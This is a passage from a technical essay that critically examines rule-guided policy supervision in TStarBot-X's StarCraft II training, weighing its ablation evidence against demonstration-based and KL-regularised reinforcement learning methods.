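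On the remaining visit it morphs the Lair and eventually receives a win or a loss, which also depends on everything else in the match. This is the *credit assignment* problem. In the simplest policy gradient method, every action in an episode gets the same signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that reaches its goal after ten actions, all of which become more likely, including any that didn't help. The problem gets worse as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of language-model agents that work over many turns, describes how a wrong tool call on the third turn can receive the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

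In an even match, the result has a standard deviation of about 1. If the right action improves the expected result by 0.2, measuring that gain with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 tries of the action. If each match contains one critical state and the policy tries the right action there with probability $p = 0.001$, this requires about 100,000 matches. Learning can begin earlier, but the individual updates are mostly noise.

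TStarBot-X's value network removes some of this noise by comparing results with its predictions, but it has little data on positions that the agent seldom reaches. The rule term does not include the match result, so it changes the policy in the same way after a win as after a loss.

Some methods receive no signal if every attempt fails. This is common when training language models on mathematics, where the program often compares several attempts at the same problem. *POPE* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters produced a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in a training set, even with 32 attempts at each. When all attempts earn nothing, the gradient is exactly zero, which *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) calls a "learning cliff". Outside knowledge helps here too. On hard problems, showing the model a full solution prefix raised its average reward from 0.091 to 0.790.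 This knowledge enters through the model's input instead of its loss, but it also makes the right behaviour common enough to learn from.

### Chains of prerequisites

The agent must build a Lair, then a Hydralisk Den, then Hydralisks. If it has one chance at each of these three steps and takes it with a probability of 1%, it completes the chain once in a million tries. The agents in TStarBot-X's 57-day run played about 25.7 million matches in total, so even if Hydralisks had been the right choice in every match, the agents would have completed the chain about 26 times.

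This figure overstates the difficulty, because an agent that fails to morph a Lair now can try again a moment later. With 30 chances at each step, the probability of completing a step rises from 1% to 26%, and the probability of completing the whole chain rises to about 1 in 57. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how long the agent has before the Mutalisks decide the match.

Extra chances do not solve another problem, which is that the value of the Lair depends on what the agent does next. Suppose that the complete chain is worth 0.2 and that an unused Lair costs 0.01 in wasted resources. If the agent follows up with a Den and Hydralisks only once in 10,000 times, morphing the Lair changes its expected result by

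$$0.0001\times0.2-0.01\approx-0.01.$$

The policy gradient then makes the Lair less likely. It would make the Lair more likely only if the agent followed up more than 5% of the time, but the agent can't practise the follow-up without a Lair. Rules for the early steps solve this problem. Han and colleagues wrote one for the Lair and one for the Den, but none for training Hydralisks. That leaves the agent one step to discover through reward, at odds of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in a million.

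The "combination lock" in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) is a textbook example that isolates the same difficulty. At each step, one action leads onwards and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent that explores at random has to guess every step correctly in a single episode. With two actions and 50 steps, this takes $2^{50}$ episodes on average, or about a quadrillion. But *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that an agent that deliberately seeks out states it has not yet tried can solve a similar task of $N$ steps within $N$ episodes.

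Better exploration can thus replace an expert in a small, orderly world. It is much harder to apply in StarCraft II, where almost every position is new in some respect and most novelty is useless. *StarCraft II* (2017) describes the first learning agents for the full game. They could not beat the easiest built-in opponent, even when they received the game's running score as a reward at every step.

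### What carries over to similar states

Since all states share the network's weights, a rule also changes the policy in states that the expert never labelled. For a small learning rate $\eta$, a rule update in state $s$ changes the scores $z$ in another state $s'$ by approximately

$$\Delta z(s')\approx\eta\,K(s',s)\,\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The bracketed term is the rule's push in $s$. The matrix $K$ measures how similarly the scores in the two states depend on the network's weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a general version of this formula, from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, to study how training a language model on one prompt affects its answers to others.

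A toy network makes the effect concrete. Let the Lair's score be a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features. $K$ then simply counts the features that are present in both states:

| State | Air threat seen | Own base is a Hatchery | First five minutes | Change in the Lair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutalisks in view (the labelled state) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Early sight of a Spire, the building that Mutalisks need | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
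| Early Zergling attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The agent learns to react to a Spire, which the expert never mentioned. It also becomes more likely to morph a Lair during a Zergling attack, when it needs its resources for defence.

An agent can correct this kind of mistake from reward more easily than it can discover a missing action. Once it often morphs a Lair during Zergling attacks, it collects plenty of evidence that this loses matches, and the correcting push $p(1-p)|\Delta|$ is no longer tiny. But the network must be able to tell the situations apart. Mei and Osband construct an extreme case in which it can't. One parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally common states, and the action earns +10 in one and −100 in the other. The ordinary policy gradient correctly learns to avoid the action.

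Adding a rule that recommends the action in the good state changes the outcome. Scale the rewards to +0.1 and −1, so that they fit StarCraft II's range, and give the rule a weight of $\lambda$. The total push on the shared parameter is then

$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}-0.45\,p\right).$$

With a weight of 1, this is positive for every $p$ below one, so the agent ends up always taking the action and loses 0.45 per episode on average. With a weight of 0.1, the agent settles at taking the action with a probability of about 0.11. The rule is correct in the state the expert wrote it for, and all the harm comes from the other state.

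Real networks are far more flexible, but their updates still spread widely. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action. A single update, computed from a small batch of experience, changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that this would take 1,000 updates. Much of the change was unrelated to improving the policy, since it continued after performance had levelled off. Training on labelled states will therefore almost certainly change the policy in unlabelled states, but the change may not be useful.

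The best evidence for useful generalisation comes from another experiment by Razin and colleagues. On NarrativeQA, they gave the model labels for only 1% of the training inputs and ran 40% of the usual supervised updates before starting reinforcement learning. The final reward still reached 96% of that achieved with a full supervised phase. The number of inputs with a vanishing gradient also fell considerably, so a few labels had made many unlabelled inputs learnable. But these inputs all belonged to one kind of task, whereas rules for Lairs and Overseers concern quite different decisions. *POPE* found less hopeful results when training on a mixture of easy and hard problems, which mainly sped up progress on the easy ones and often stalled or worsened performance on the hard ones.

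### Where the advantage runs out

The rule term's gradient does not depend on $\Delta$, so it is just as strong when the rule recommends a losing action, and the speed-up helps only when the expert is right.

The agent must also reach the critical state to learn from it. In Mei and colleagues' full formula, the policy gradient at a state is proportional to how often the agent visits that state, and the same holds for the rule term if the program averages it over all recorded steps. An agent that always loses to an early Zergling attack never meets Mutalisks, so a rule about Mutalisks can't help it. League training makes the agent more likely to meet Mutalisks by supplying opponents that specialise in them.

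The rule's advantage over the reward shrinks as the agent learns. With a rule weight of 1 and $\Delta=0.2$, the ratio of the rule's push to the reward's falls from 5,000 at $p=0.001$ to 10 at $p=0.5$. With a weight of 0.01, the rule's push is stronger only while $p$ is below $\lambda/\Delta=0.05$. The rule alone would take about 200 units of time to raise $p$ to that point, and the reward alone would take about 60 more to raise it to one half, compared with 2,530 for the reward from the start. A small weight can therefore keep most of the rule's benefit while letting the reward have more influence than the rule later in training.

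How much TStarBot-X stood to gain depends on how likely it was to choose the right actions when league training began. Han and colleagues do not report those probabilities, which may have been well above one in a thousand because the agent had already learned to imitate human players, with extra weight on the orders those players rarely gave.

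## What the StarCraft II experiments found

TStarBot-X appears to be the only agent trained with RGPS, so most of the evidence for the method comes from one project. The rules clearly changed how that agent played, but there is little evidence that they made it stronger.

### The setting and the rules

Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X only in Zerg-against-Zerg matches on a single map, Kairos Junction. They used 144 Nvidia V100 GPUs (96 for training and 48 for computing the agents' actions) and 13,440 CPU cores, which ran 6,720 matches at a time, compared with 192,000 for AlphaStar. They estimate that TStarBot-X produced new game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

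Han and colleagues developed RGPS because of this shortage of data. They had first tried several times to copy AlphaStar's league at their own scale. Within a few days, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push, and the other agents in the league built little else.

They then wrote six rules for the main agent, including morphing a Lair, building a Hydralisk Den or Spire after seeing enemy air units, and morphing an Overseer after seeing signs that the opponent is preparing to build Lurkers.

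In most matches, fewer loss terms worked against these rules than the full sum suggests. Han and colleagues mention in the first version of their paper that the distillation term, which pulls the agent towards the imitating network, is active only in the first four minutes of a match. After that, only the reward and the entropy term can pull the agent away from a rule.

### Four runs of a week each

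To find out what each technique contributes, Han and colleagues trained four leagues for a week each, adding one technique at a time:

| Run | Exploiters | Rule term | KL term to the agent's earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Surrogate | AlphaStar's types | no | no |
| Diversified league training | more varied | no | no |
| The same with RGPS | more varied | yes | no |
| The same with RGPS and DAPO | more varied | yes | yes |

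*AlphaStar Surrogate* is the copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters.

*Diversified league training* gives the main agent more varied opponents. Han and colleagues further train several versions of the imitating network, each on human matches featuring one unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks. Some exploiters start from these specialised networks. Others continue from earlier exploiters that still do well against the main agent. One type of exploiter preferably continues from a predecessor that wins between 20% and 50% of its matches against the main agent, so that the main agent always has opponents close to its level.

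*DAPO* (divergence-augmented policy optimisation) is meant to make updates more stable by penalising an agent for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Each agent saves a copy of itself about every 12 hours, and a KL term keeps it close to that copy for the next 12 hours. Like the rule term, this is a KL penalty added to the loss, but it brings in no outside knowledge because the agent is compared only with its own earlier policy.

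Han and colleagues compared the runs by *relative population performance*, which rates one population of agents against another. A plain average of win rates would be misleading in a game like StarCraft II, because a population can raise its average by beating many copies of the same weak opponent. In this measure, each side instead chooses which of its agents to send, and how often, so as to do as well as possible against the other side's best choice. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), describe ROA-Star, a later agent from Tencent, and write the measure for populations $A$ and $B$ as

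$$\mathrm{RPP}(A)=P_A^{\top}M_{AB}\,P_B.$$

The matrix $M_{AB}$ holds the win rate of every agent in $A$ against every agent in $B$. $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their agents at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own probabilities. A value of 0.5 means the populations are equally strong. ROA-Star's league scored 0.78 against a copy of AlphaStar's league after ten days of training.

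Adding RGPS to diversified league training increased strength only slightly. Han and colleagues plot the scores but do not give them in the text.

A slight gain could still hide a useful rule. Suppose that league A has one agent that builds Roaches and another that builds Hydralisks, while league B has a Roach agent and a Mutalisk agent. Let A's win rates be:

| | B sends Roaches | B sends Mutalisks |
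|---|---|---|
| A sends Roaches | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A sends Hydralisks | 0.40 | 0.80 |

At equilibrium, A sends its Roach agent 57% of the time, B sends its Roach agent 71% of the time, and A scores 0.514. If a rule improves A's Hydralisk agent so that it beats the Mutalisks in 90% of matches instead of 80%, A's score rises only to 0.525, because B already rarely sent Mutalisks and now sends them even less.

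The slight gain could also be chance. Two runs with identical settings don't produce equally strong agents, because they start from different random numbers and meet different opponents. Han and colleagues don't report running any of the arms with RGPS more than once, so the size of this variation is unknown, and a small difference between two single runs is very weak evidence. Suppose the score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 and RGPS really adds 0.02. Detecting this gain with the usual 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 35 runs with the rules and 35 without, or 70 weeks of training if each run takes a week and they are done one after another.

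The test's length of one week also makes the result hard to interpret. The rules should help most at the start, when the agent seldom takes the right action by itself, so a large benefit should have appeared within the week. But a Lair is useless until the agent has learned what to do with it, and it can learn that only from the reward. In a longer run, the gain might have grown, or it might equally have vanished as the agent without rules caught up.

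A run of AlphaStar Surrogate with RGPS alone would have helped. It might well have shown no gain, because opponents that only rush with Zerglings or push with Roaches seldom create the situations that the rules cover. Diversified league training produces opponents that use Mutalisks, and RGPS teaches the agent how to respond to them, so the two techniques probably work better together than apart. But there are no results for RGPS in ordinary self-play, which is where someone with a small budget would want to use the rules.

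The other missing run is DAPO without RGPS. Han and colleagues added DAPO last, on top of the rules, so the rules might contribute nothing once DAPO is active.

The experiments also kept the rule weight and the set of rules fixed. Because they used all six rules together, one rule may account for the whole gain, or a good rule may have made up for a harmful one.

### Following the rules and winning

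The clearer result is that the main agent took the actions named in the rules much more often with RGPS than without it. Han and colleagues conclude that the agent learns this part of the game's logic easily and can then explore longer-term strategy.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but we would expect the same result from almost any working implementation. The rule term penalizes the agent for not morphing a Lair when the rule calls for one, so a failure to morph more Lairs would have meant that there was a bug or that the rule weight was far too small. A rule that told the agent to build a useless building would pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that a rule is useful.

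Han and colleagues do not report win rates for the main agents with and without rules against the same Mutalisk exploiter, a comparison that could test whether the rules help. The first version of their paper contains some evidence that comes closer to such a test. It describes an earlier 33-day run on 288 GPUs, also with RGPS but with a slightly different league. They had the main agent play 100 matches against each of three exploiters and 100 against itself, and counted the units it built.

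The agent built large numbers of Hydralisks against the Mutalisk exploiter but preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers against itself, so it was adapting to its opponent. The rules that Han and colleagues name for this run cover only the steps up to and including the Hydralisk Den. The agent went beyond these rules by using the Den to produce Hydralisks, a step it could have learned from the reward. However, it may also have remembered Hydralisks from the human matches it had imitated, and there was no agent without rules for comparison.

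The result with the Lurker exploiter was weaker. The main agent built more Overseers against it, as the rule demands, but struggled against Lurkers in the one match it lost to a human player in that run. According to Han and colleagues, the agent had learned that it needed an Overseer but could not operate it properly. An Overseer has to fly with the army, close enough to reveal the Lurkers and far enough back to survive, and no rule covered this. Judged only by the number of Overseers it built, the agent would have appeared successful in these matches.

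Han and colleagues also admit that this agent was poor at scouting (sending units to find out what the opponent is building). This directly limits RGPS, because a rule that begins "after seeing enemy air units" can't apply until the agent has seen some. An agent that scouts badly sees them only when they arrive at its base, which is too late to start on a Lair. A higher rate of Lairs in critical states would not show this problem, since a state only becomes critical once the agent has seen the air units.

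One observation from the same run suggests that the agent could learn some counters without help. For a while, the main agent built Spore Crawlers whenever the opponent walled off its base, before it had seen any sign of an air attack. A strong exploiter in the league was then beating it with a wall followed by fast Mutalisks. Han and colleagues rightly present the main agent's behaviour as overfitting. But the agent had also found a defence against Mutalisks and a cue for starting it early, and none of the rules named for that run mention Spore Crawlers. Unlike a Hydralisk, a Spore Crawler needs no Lair or Hydralisk Den, so a single lucky choice is enough to earn a reward.

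The first version also contains a stronger claim for RGPS, that AlphaStar's training losses without the rule term fail to find many critical strategies. The main evidence is a five-day run with AlphaStar's league, in which the agents ended up using little besides Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers. That league lacked the specialised exploiters, so hardly any opponents could exploit the main agent's lack of an answer to Mutalisks. The lack of such opponents explains the narrow choice of units at least as well as the lack of rules does.

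### The 57-day run and the human matches

After the 57-day main run, Han and colleagues invited four strong human players to play against the result:

| Opponent's league | Matches won by TStarBot-X | Matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 11 | 0 |
| Master | 13 | 0 |
| Grandmaster | 7 | 0 |
| Grandmaster | 4 | 1 |

This is an impressive record for an agent with a network of 20 million parameters, a seventh of AlphaStar's size, but it comes from few players. The agent won 11 of 12 matches against the two Grandmasters. Even treating these matches as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. One of the Grandmasters also exposed the agent's weakness at multitasking and at coping with an opponent who multitasked.

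None of these results can be attributed to RGPS, because Han and colleagues did not train a comparison agent in the same way but without the rules. The agent that the players faced had also gone through a carefully tuned imitation phase and diversified league training, and its progress visibly sped up when DAPO was switched on after day 42. Because of the cost, Han and colleagues did not repeat the main run in any form.

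The jump after day 42 is only a before-and-after comparison within one run, but a separate week-long run also supports DAPO. The only evidence for RGPS is a slight difference between two such runs.

Han and colleagues conclude that RGPS is "an effective way to fuse human knowledge into a neural network" that avoids tedious exploration. The first part is literally true, since the knowledge did get into the network and the agent continued to improve while the rules were active. Establishing the second part would require a run that reached the same strength sooner with the rules than without them, and a slight gain after one week does not show this. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the project's new techniques together are necessary for the agent's performance. Their own comparison suggests that RGPS was not necessary, because the league without it was only slightly weaker.

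### What came after TStarBot-X

There seems to be no published replication of RGPS, and no later system that uses it in the form Han and colleagues describe. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) has a similar name but describes a different method, in which a program extracts rules from a trained policy and then imposes them on that policy as it acts, without further training.

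The closest relative is a part of ROA-Star, two of whose authors had also worked on TStarBot-X. Some of ROA-Star's exploiters have the task of carrying out an unusual build order, a list of the first 20 or so buildings and units from a recorded human match. At the first item that the exploiter gets wrong, Huang and colleagues add a *strategy-guided loss*

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sg}}=-\sum_i e^{(i)}\log\pi_\theta(a^{(i)}\mid s),$$

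where $e$ is 1 for the item that should have come next and 0 for everything else. (The policy also receives the history of the match and a description of the build order, which the formula here leaves out.) This is the RGPS loss with a one-hot target. The difference lies in where the target comes from. Nobody writes a condition or names a critical state, because the recorded match supplies the correct item and the exploiter's own mistake marks the moment. Huang and colleagues also switch the loss off for actions that have nothing to do with production, so that it can't interfere with how the agent moves its army.

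They tested the method on six build orders that the main agent rarely managed to execute. They measured how often an exploiter produced the last item correctly, given that it had got everything before it right. With AlphaStar's reward for following a build order, the figure was 0 in all six cases. With the new loss and a new reward, it was between 0.50 and 0.80. The new reward counts each correct item up to the first mistake, and it accounts for part of the improvement. This again measures compliance, which is less of a problem here because an exploiter is meant to try out a given strategy, while the main agent is meant to win.

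For the main agent, Huang and colleagues dropped hand-written rules altogether. They trained a separate network on human matches to predict the units and technology that the opponent is hiding, and fed its internal summary of the opponent's strategy to the agent. They also rewarded the agent for scouting that improved these predictions. Then they ran the kind of test that is missing for RGPS, and compared win rates against four fixed strategies (the race in ROA-Star is Protoss):

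| Opponent's strategy | AlphaStar's method | With opponent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Void Rays, a flying unit | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine, for invisible attackers | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with a teleport upgrade | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

The largest gain, 30 percentage points, is in the match-up where the agent had been weakest. Each result again comes from a single five-day training run, but a difference that large is much harder to attribute to chance.

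After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 matches against each of three professional players and won 10, 12 and 10 of them. It played a different race from TStarBot-X and had 64 dedicated GPUs for each agent in its league, so these results don't establish which system is stronger. But they show that an agent can learn to respond to its opponents at a professional level without hand-written rules like those in RGPS.

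Since then, much of the research on StarCraft II has moved to language models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) traces the change to TextStarCraft II, a 2024 interface that presents the game as text and leaves out detailed unit control. These studies often test against the game's built-in opponents. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), a language model proposes an action, a second model predicts its consequences, and the first revises its plan. This raised win rates by 30%, 15% and 30% against the built-in opponent at levels 5, 6 and 7. TStarBot-X's imitating network had already beaten level 7 in 90% of matches before any reinforcement learning, though it had a far more detailed interface. Other projects use a language model only for planning, as in *JEV-Star* (2026), or have coding agents do the work of game-AI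 researchers, as in *Compiled Agency* (2026).

A language model's training text usually includes the fact that Hydralisks beat Mutalisks, so there is less need for a special loss to teach it. This may be one reason nobody has returned to RGPS. Expert rules still work rather well, at least in the older game StarCraft: Brood War. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour each to write a complete program that plays the game. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced programs that won 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people.

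## The case for demonstrations and whole-policy teachers

Han and colleagues report that the Grandmasters who played against TStarBot-X praised it for placing its Overlords perfectly and running its economy like a professional. No rule covered either skill. The six rules only specify what to build or morph after a particular enemy sighting: a Lair, an Overseer, a Lurker Den, a Spire or Hydralisk Den, a Viper and a Hive. The agent must have learned both skills from human matches or from reward.

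The main argument for demonstrations is that experts can do much more than they can write down as rule conditions, and a recording of their play includes the skills they used but couldn't write down. Experts also don't have to know which decisions are critical. A rule list gives the agent no help with decisions its author forgot, whereas a teacher that gives action probabilities in every state covers those too. For example, the Overseer rule got TStarBot-X to build the unit but not to fly it properly, while a recorded match shows how to do both.

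Some knowledge can hardly be written as a rule. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. In one task, the agent has to find the same goal in a maze several times, each time from a new starting point, so remembering the layout helps. An agent trained on all 30 tasks from reward alone never learned to do this. A student that also learned to match a specialist's action probabilities did learn it. Those probabilities contain nothing about memory, but the student could only predict them by remembering the maze.

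### Imitation as a starting point

The simplest way to use recordings is to train the policy to copy them and then switch to reinforcement learning. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much this contributes to AlphaStar in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and a limited number of training steps. They rated the agents in Elo, a scale on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten games for every loss:

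| Use of human matches | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reward only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reward | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL term to the imitating network | 1,400 |
| The same, with a human strategy to follow in each match | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418, so the agent without human data was weaker than the weakest opponent that plays. Imitation alone raised the rating by nearly 800 points.

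Reinforcement learning after imitation added a surprisingly small 84 points. One possible reason is that the agent loses what it copied. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) describe in *XQCfD* how this happens in robotics, where many methods train the policy to choose actions that a second network, the critic, rates highly. The critic's ratings are random at first, so they don't favor the copied policy's good actions, and training quickly replaces that policy. Many such methods then need millions of steps to return to their starting performance.

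### A KL term in every state

AlphaStar's remedy is a KL term, applied in every state the agent reaches, that penalizes divergence from the imitating network. In the table above, this term adds 380 points, equivalent to winning about 90% of games against the version without it. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, because the term keeps the agent trying many of the things that people do.

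XQCfD does much the same for robot arms and hands. It first trains a policy to copy about 200 demonstrations per task, trains the critic on them too, and then adds a KL term that penalises divergence from the copied policy. When Palenicek and colleagues removed this term, the agent lost its skill completely and never recovered in 6 of 11 tasks. In the other five, the copied policy had rarely succeeded, so it had little skill to lose. XQCfD uses the reverse KL, which is a poor way to teach an action that the policy hardly ever takes. But here the policy starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the term only has to preserve behaviour.

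The teacher can also be an agent that learned from reward. In kickstarting, the method of Schmitt and colleagues, the student plays, and its loss includes an extra term, the cross-entropy between the teacher's action probabilities and its own. This term has the same gradient as the forward KL in RGPS, but it applies in every state the student reaches.

With a specialist teacher for each task, the student averaged 73.8% of human performance, against 51.9% for the same network trained from scratch, and it passed a score of 50 in about a tenth of the steps. In one task, a game of laser tag in a maze with a single opponent, encounters were so rare that neither the agent trained from scratch nor the specialist for that game learned anything. The student did learn the game, because it could apply what it had learned from another specialist, trained on a version with three opponents, where rewards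 are more frequent.

Kickstarting has remained in use. The 265-million-parameter agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) learned from a 23-million-parameter teacher for its first four billion steps. This saves training time, but somebody has to train the teacher first. A new game may not have one, in which case the designers have to go back to recorded demonstrations.

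### Demonstrations that stay in training

A further possibility is to leave the agent alone in its own states and keep training it on the expert's. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, or DQfD, by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), does this for agents that learn the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and take the best one. For each recorded state, with expert action $a_E$, it adds the loss

$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E),$$

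where the margin $\ell$ is zero for the expert's action and positive for all others. Suppose that the margin is 0.8 and that the network values the expert's Lair at 0.3 and Zerglings at 0.5. The loss is then $1.3-0.3=1.0$, and it reaches zero only when the Lair leads by at least 0.8.

The margin is needed because recordings show what the expert did and almost never what would have happened after a different action. Without it, the network could assign a high value to an action the expert never took, and the usual updates would spread that error to earlier states. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored better than a strong method without demonstrations in 41 of 42 Atari games, and the other method needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, which a policy that only copied the demonstrations would be unlikely to do.

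Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, applied the idea to policy gradients. Their method, DAPG, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail, using 25 demonstrations for each task. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) writes its gradient as

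$$g=\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{own play}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;+\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a),$$

with a weight $w$ that fades during training. The second sum has the same form as the RGPS update with a one-hot target. It differs only in the choice of states, which here are all those that the expert visited.

With the demonstrations, training took the equivalent of a few hours on a robot, and the resulting movements were more natural and coped better with changes in the environment. Learning from reward alone also worked, but only with a lot of manual work on the reward. People could not demonstrate turning the pen in virtual reality because it was too difficult without a sense of touch, so Rajeswaran and colleagues took those demonstrations from an agent they had trained on a carefully designed reward. *Dexterous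 Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used DAPG on real hardware.

A small StarCraft II project tried both kinds of term. Opanowicz (2021), in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, trained a network on about 18,000 human matches with a single graphics card, then continued with reward in three ways. These are the wins per 100 games against two of the game's built-in opponents, averaged over the three races:

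| Training | Medium opponent | Hard opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20 | 2 |
| Reward, with continued imitation of human matches | 50 | 15 |
| Reward, with a KL term; the teacher reads the student's memory | 56 | 9 |
| Reward, with a KL term; the teacher keeps its own memory | 64 | 4 |

The KL term made training more stable, especially when the teacher followed each match from the start with its own memory. Continued imitation was the least stable but produced the most unusual strategy, a quick attack with small waves of basic infantry, and the best results against the Hard opponent. Opanowicz suspects that the agent found this strategy because no KL term constrained it. However, this agent trained only against an Easy opponent, while the other two trained against a mixture of Easy and Medium ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL term.

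### Rare decisions in recorded matches

Copying also has difficulty with rare decisions. The imitation loss averages over all recorded steps, so an order that players give once per match contributes very little to it, however important the order is. Training therefore does little to make the network learn that order well, even though the recordings show experts giving it.

Han and colleagues ran into this problem before they had written any rules. Trained on the matches as they were, TStarBot-X's imitating network won 68% of its games against the built-in Elite opponent. They then changed how much each recorded action counts:

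- "No operation" got a weight of 0.2.
- "Smart", an all-purpose order whose meaning depends on what the player clicks, got 0.25.
- An ability that appears less than once per match on average got a higher weight, equal to the number of matches divided by the number of times it appears, up to a maximum of 10.

All other actions kept a weight of 1. The win rate rose to 85%, and further training on 1,500 matches with at least one very strong player raised it to 90%. Ordinary imitation had therefore learned something important too weakly. But the experiment doesn't test the two changes separately, so some of the gain may come from ignoring idle steps rather than learning rare orders.

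The weights also change what the network copies. If $p(a\mid s)$ is how often human players take action $a$ in state $s$, a network that fits the weighted data perfectly ends up with

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{w(a)\,p(a\mid s)}{\sum_b w(b)\,p(b\mid s)}.$$

An ability that appears in one match out of five gets a weight of 5. In a state where players use it 4% of the time and otherwise do nothing, the network uses it 51% of the time. That may be what the copy needs if it uses the ability too rarely. But in a state where players use it only 0.1% of the time, perhaps by mistake, the network uses it 2.4% of the time. The weight reflects only how rare an action is, regardless of the situation or how much the action matters. An RGPS rule is more precise on both counts because its author picks situations where the decision is important.

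### A weak teacher holds the agent back everywhere

A policy trained to imitate players is often weaker than the players themselves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves. The version that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of Elo points weaker than they are. Versions trained on higher-rated players are stronger, but by less than the difference in the players' ratings.

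TStarBot-X's imitation policy was also weak, which Han and colleagues attribute to their small network and the use of Zerg matches only. They argue that tying the main agent to this policy with a KL term prevented the agent from improving efficiently. AlphaStar could use the same term without this problem because its imitation policy was already better than 84% of human players. To address the weak teacher, Han and colleagues added DAPO, whose teacher improves along with the agent. But the total loss in their paper still includes the old distillation term, so the faster progress with DAPO doesn't show what would have happened without the weak teacher.

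A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be on a rare decision. Suppose that the teacher morphs the Lair with a probability of 0.001 and otherwise trains Zerglings, that the Lair is worth 0.2 more, and that the KL term has a weight of $\alpha=0.1$. For the reverse KL, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is the formula that Palenicek and colleagues use,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

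and it gives the Lair a probability of only 0.7%. With the forward KL the best trade-off is about 50%, because this direction mainly requires the agent to keep training Zerglings reasonably often. Reward alone would favour the Lair every time. A smaller weight helps a lot: at $\alpha=0.02$, even the reverse KL allows 96%. But the designer has to choose one weight for thousands of decisions, and in most of them the teacher may well be right.

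The robotics results are consistent with this. On a task of picking up and placing a can, where the copied policy was already close to expert level, the strongest alternatives needed about a million more steps than XQCfD to reach its performance. On two tasks where the copied policy succeeded only 20–30% of the time, XQCfD had little advantage.

However, a policy kept close to a human-like teacher can still outperform it. Jacob and colleagues took networks trained to imitate human chess and Go players and added a search with a KL penalty for deviating from the network's policy. With some settings, the search won more than 90% of games against the network alone and also predicted human moves better than the network did. The search could find improvements because it had an accurate model of the game, which a StarCraft II agent lacks.

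### States that no expert visited

Recordings contain only the states that the expert reached. If a policy trained to copy them makes a mistake that a human wouldn't in one step out of 1,000, it gets through a 1,000-step match without such a mistake only 37% of the time. In the other matches, it ends up in positions that the recordings may not cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Rajeswaran and colleagues shook the hand's joints slightly while recording so that the demonstrations would also show how to recover from small errors.

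League training widens the gap, because exploiters may find strategies that have never come up between human players. A demonstration loss gives no training signal in those states. The KL term still applies there, because the imitating network outputs probabilities for any input, but no data supports those probabilities. Palenicek and colleagues warn that the penalty can then hold the agent to bad actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that KL terms to policies copied from demonstrations can make learning slow and unstable and the final policy worse. They propose replacing the usual neural network with a non-parametric teacher, which predicts directly from the recorded data.

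XQCfD's answer is a network whose action probabilities become nearly uniform far from the demonstrations. For $n$ actions, the reverse KL to a uniform teacher is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\ln n-H(\pi),$$

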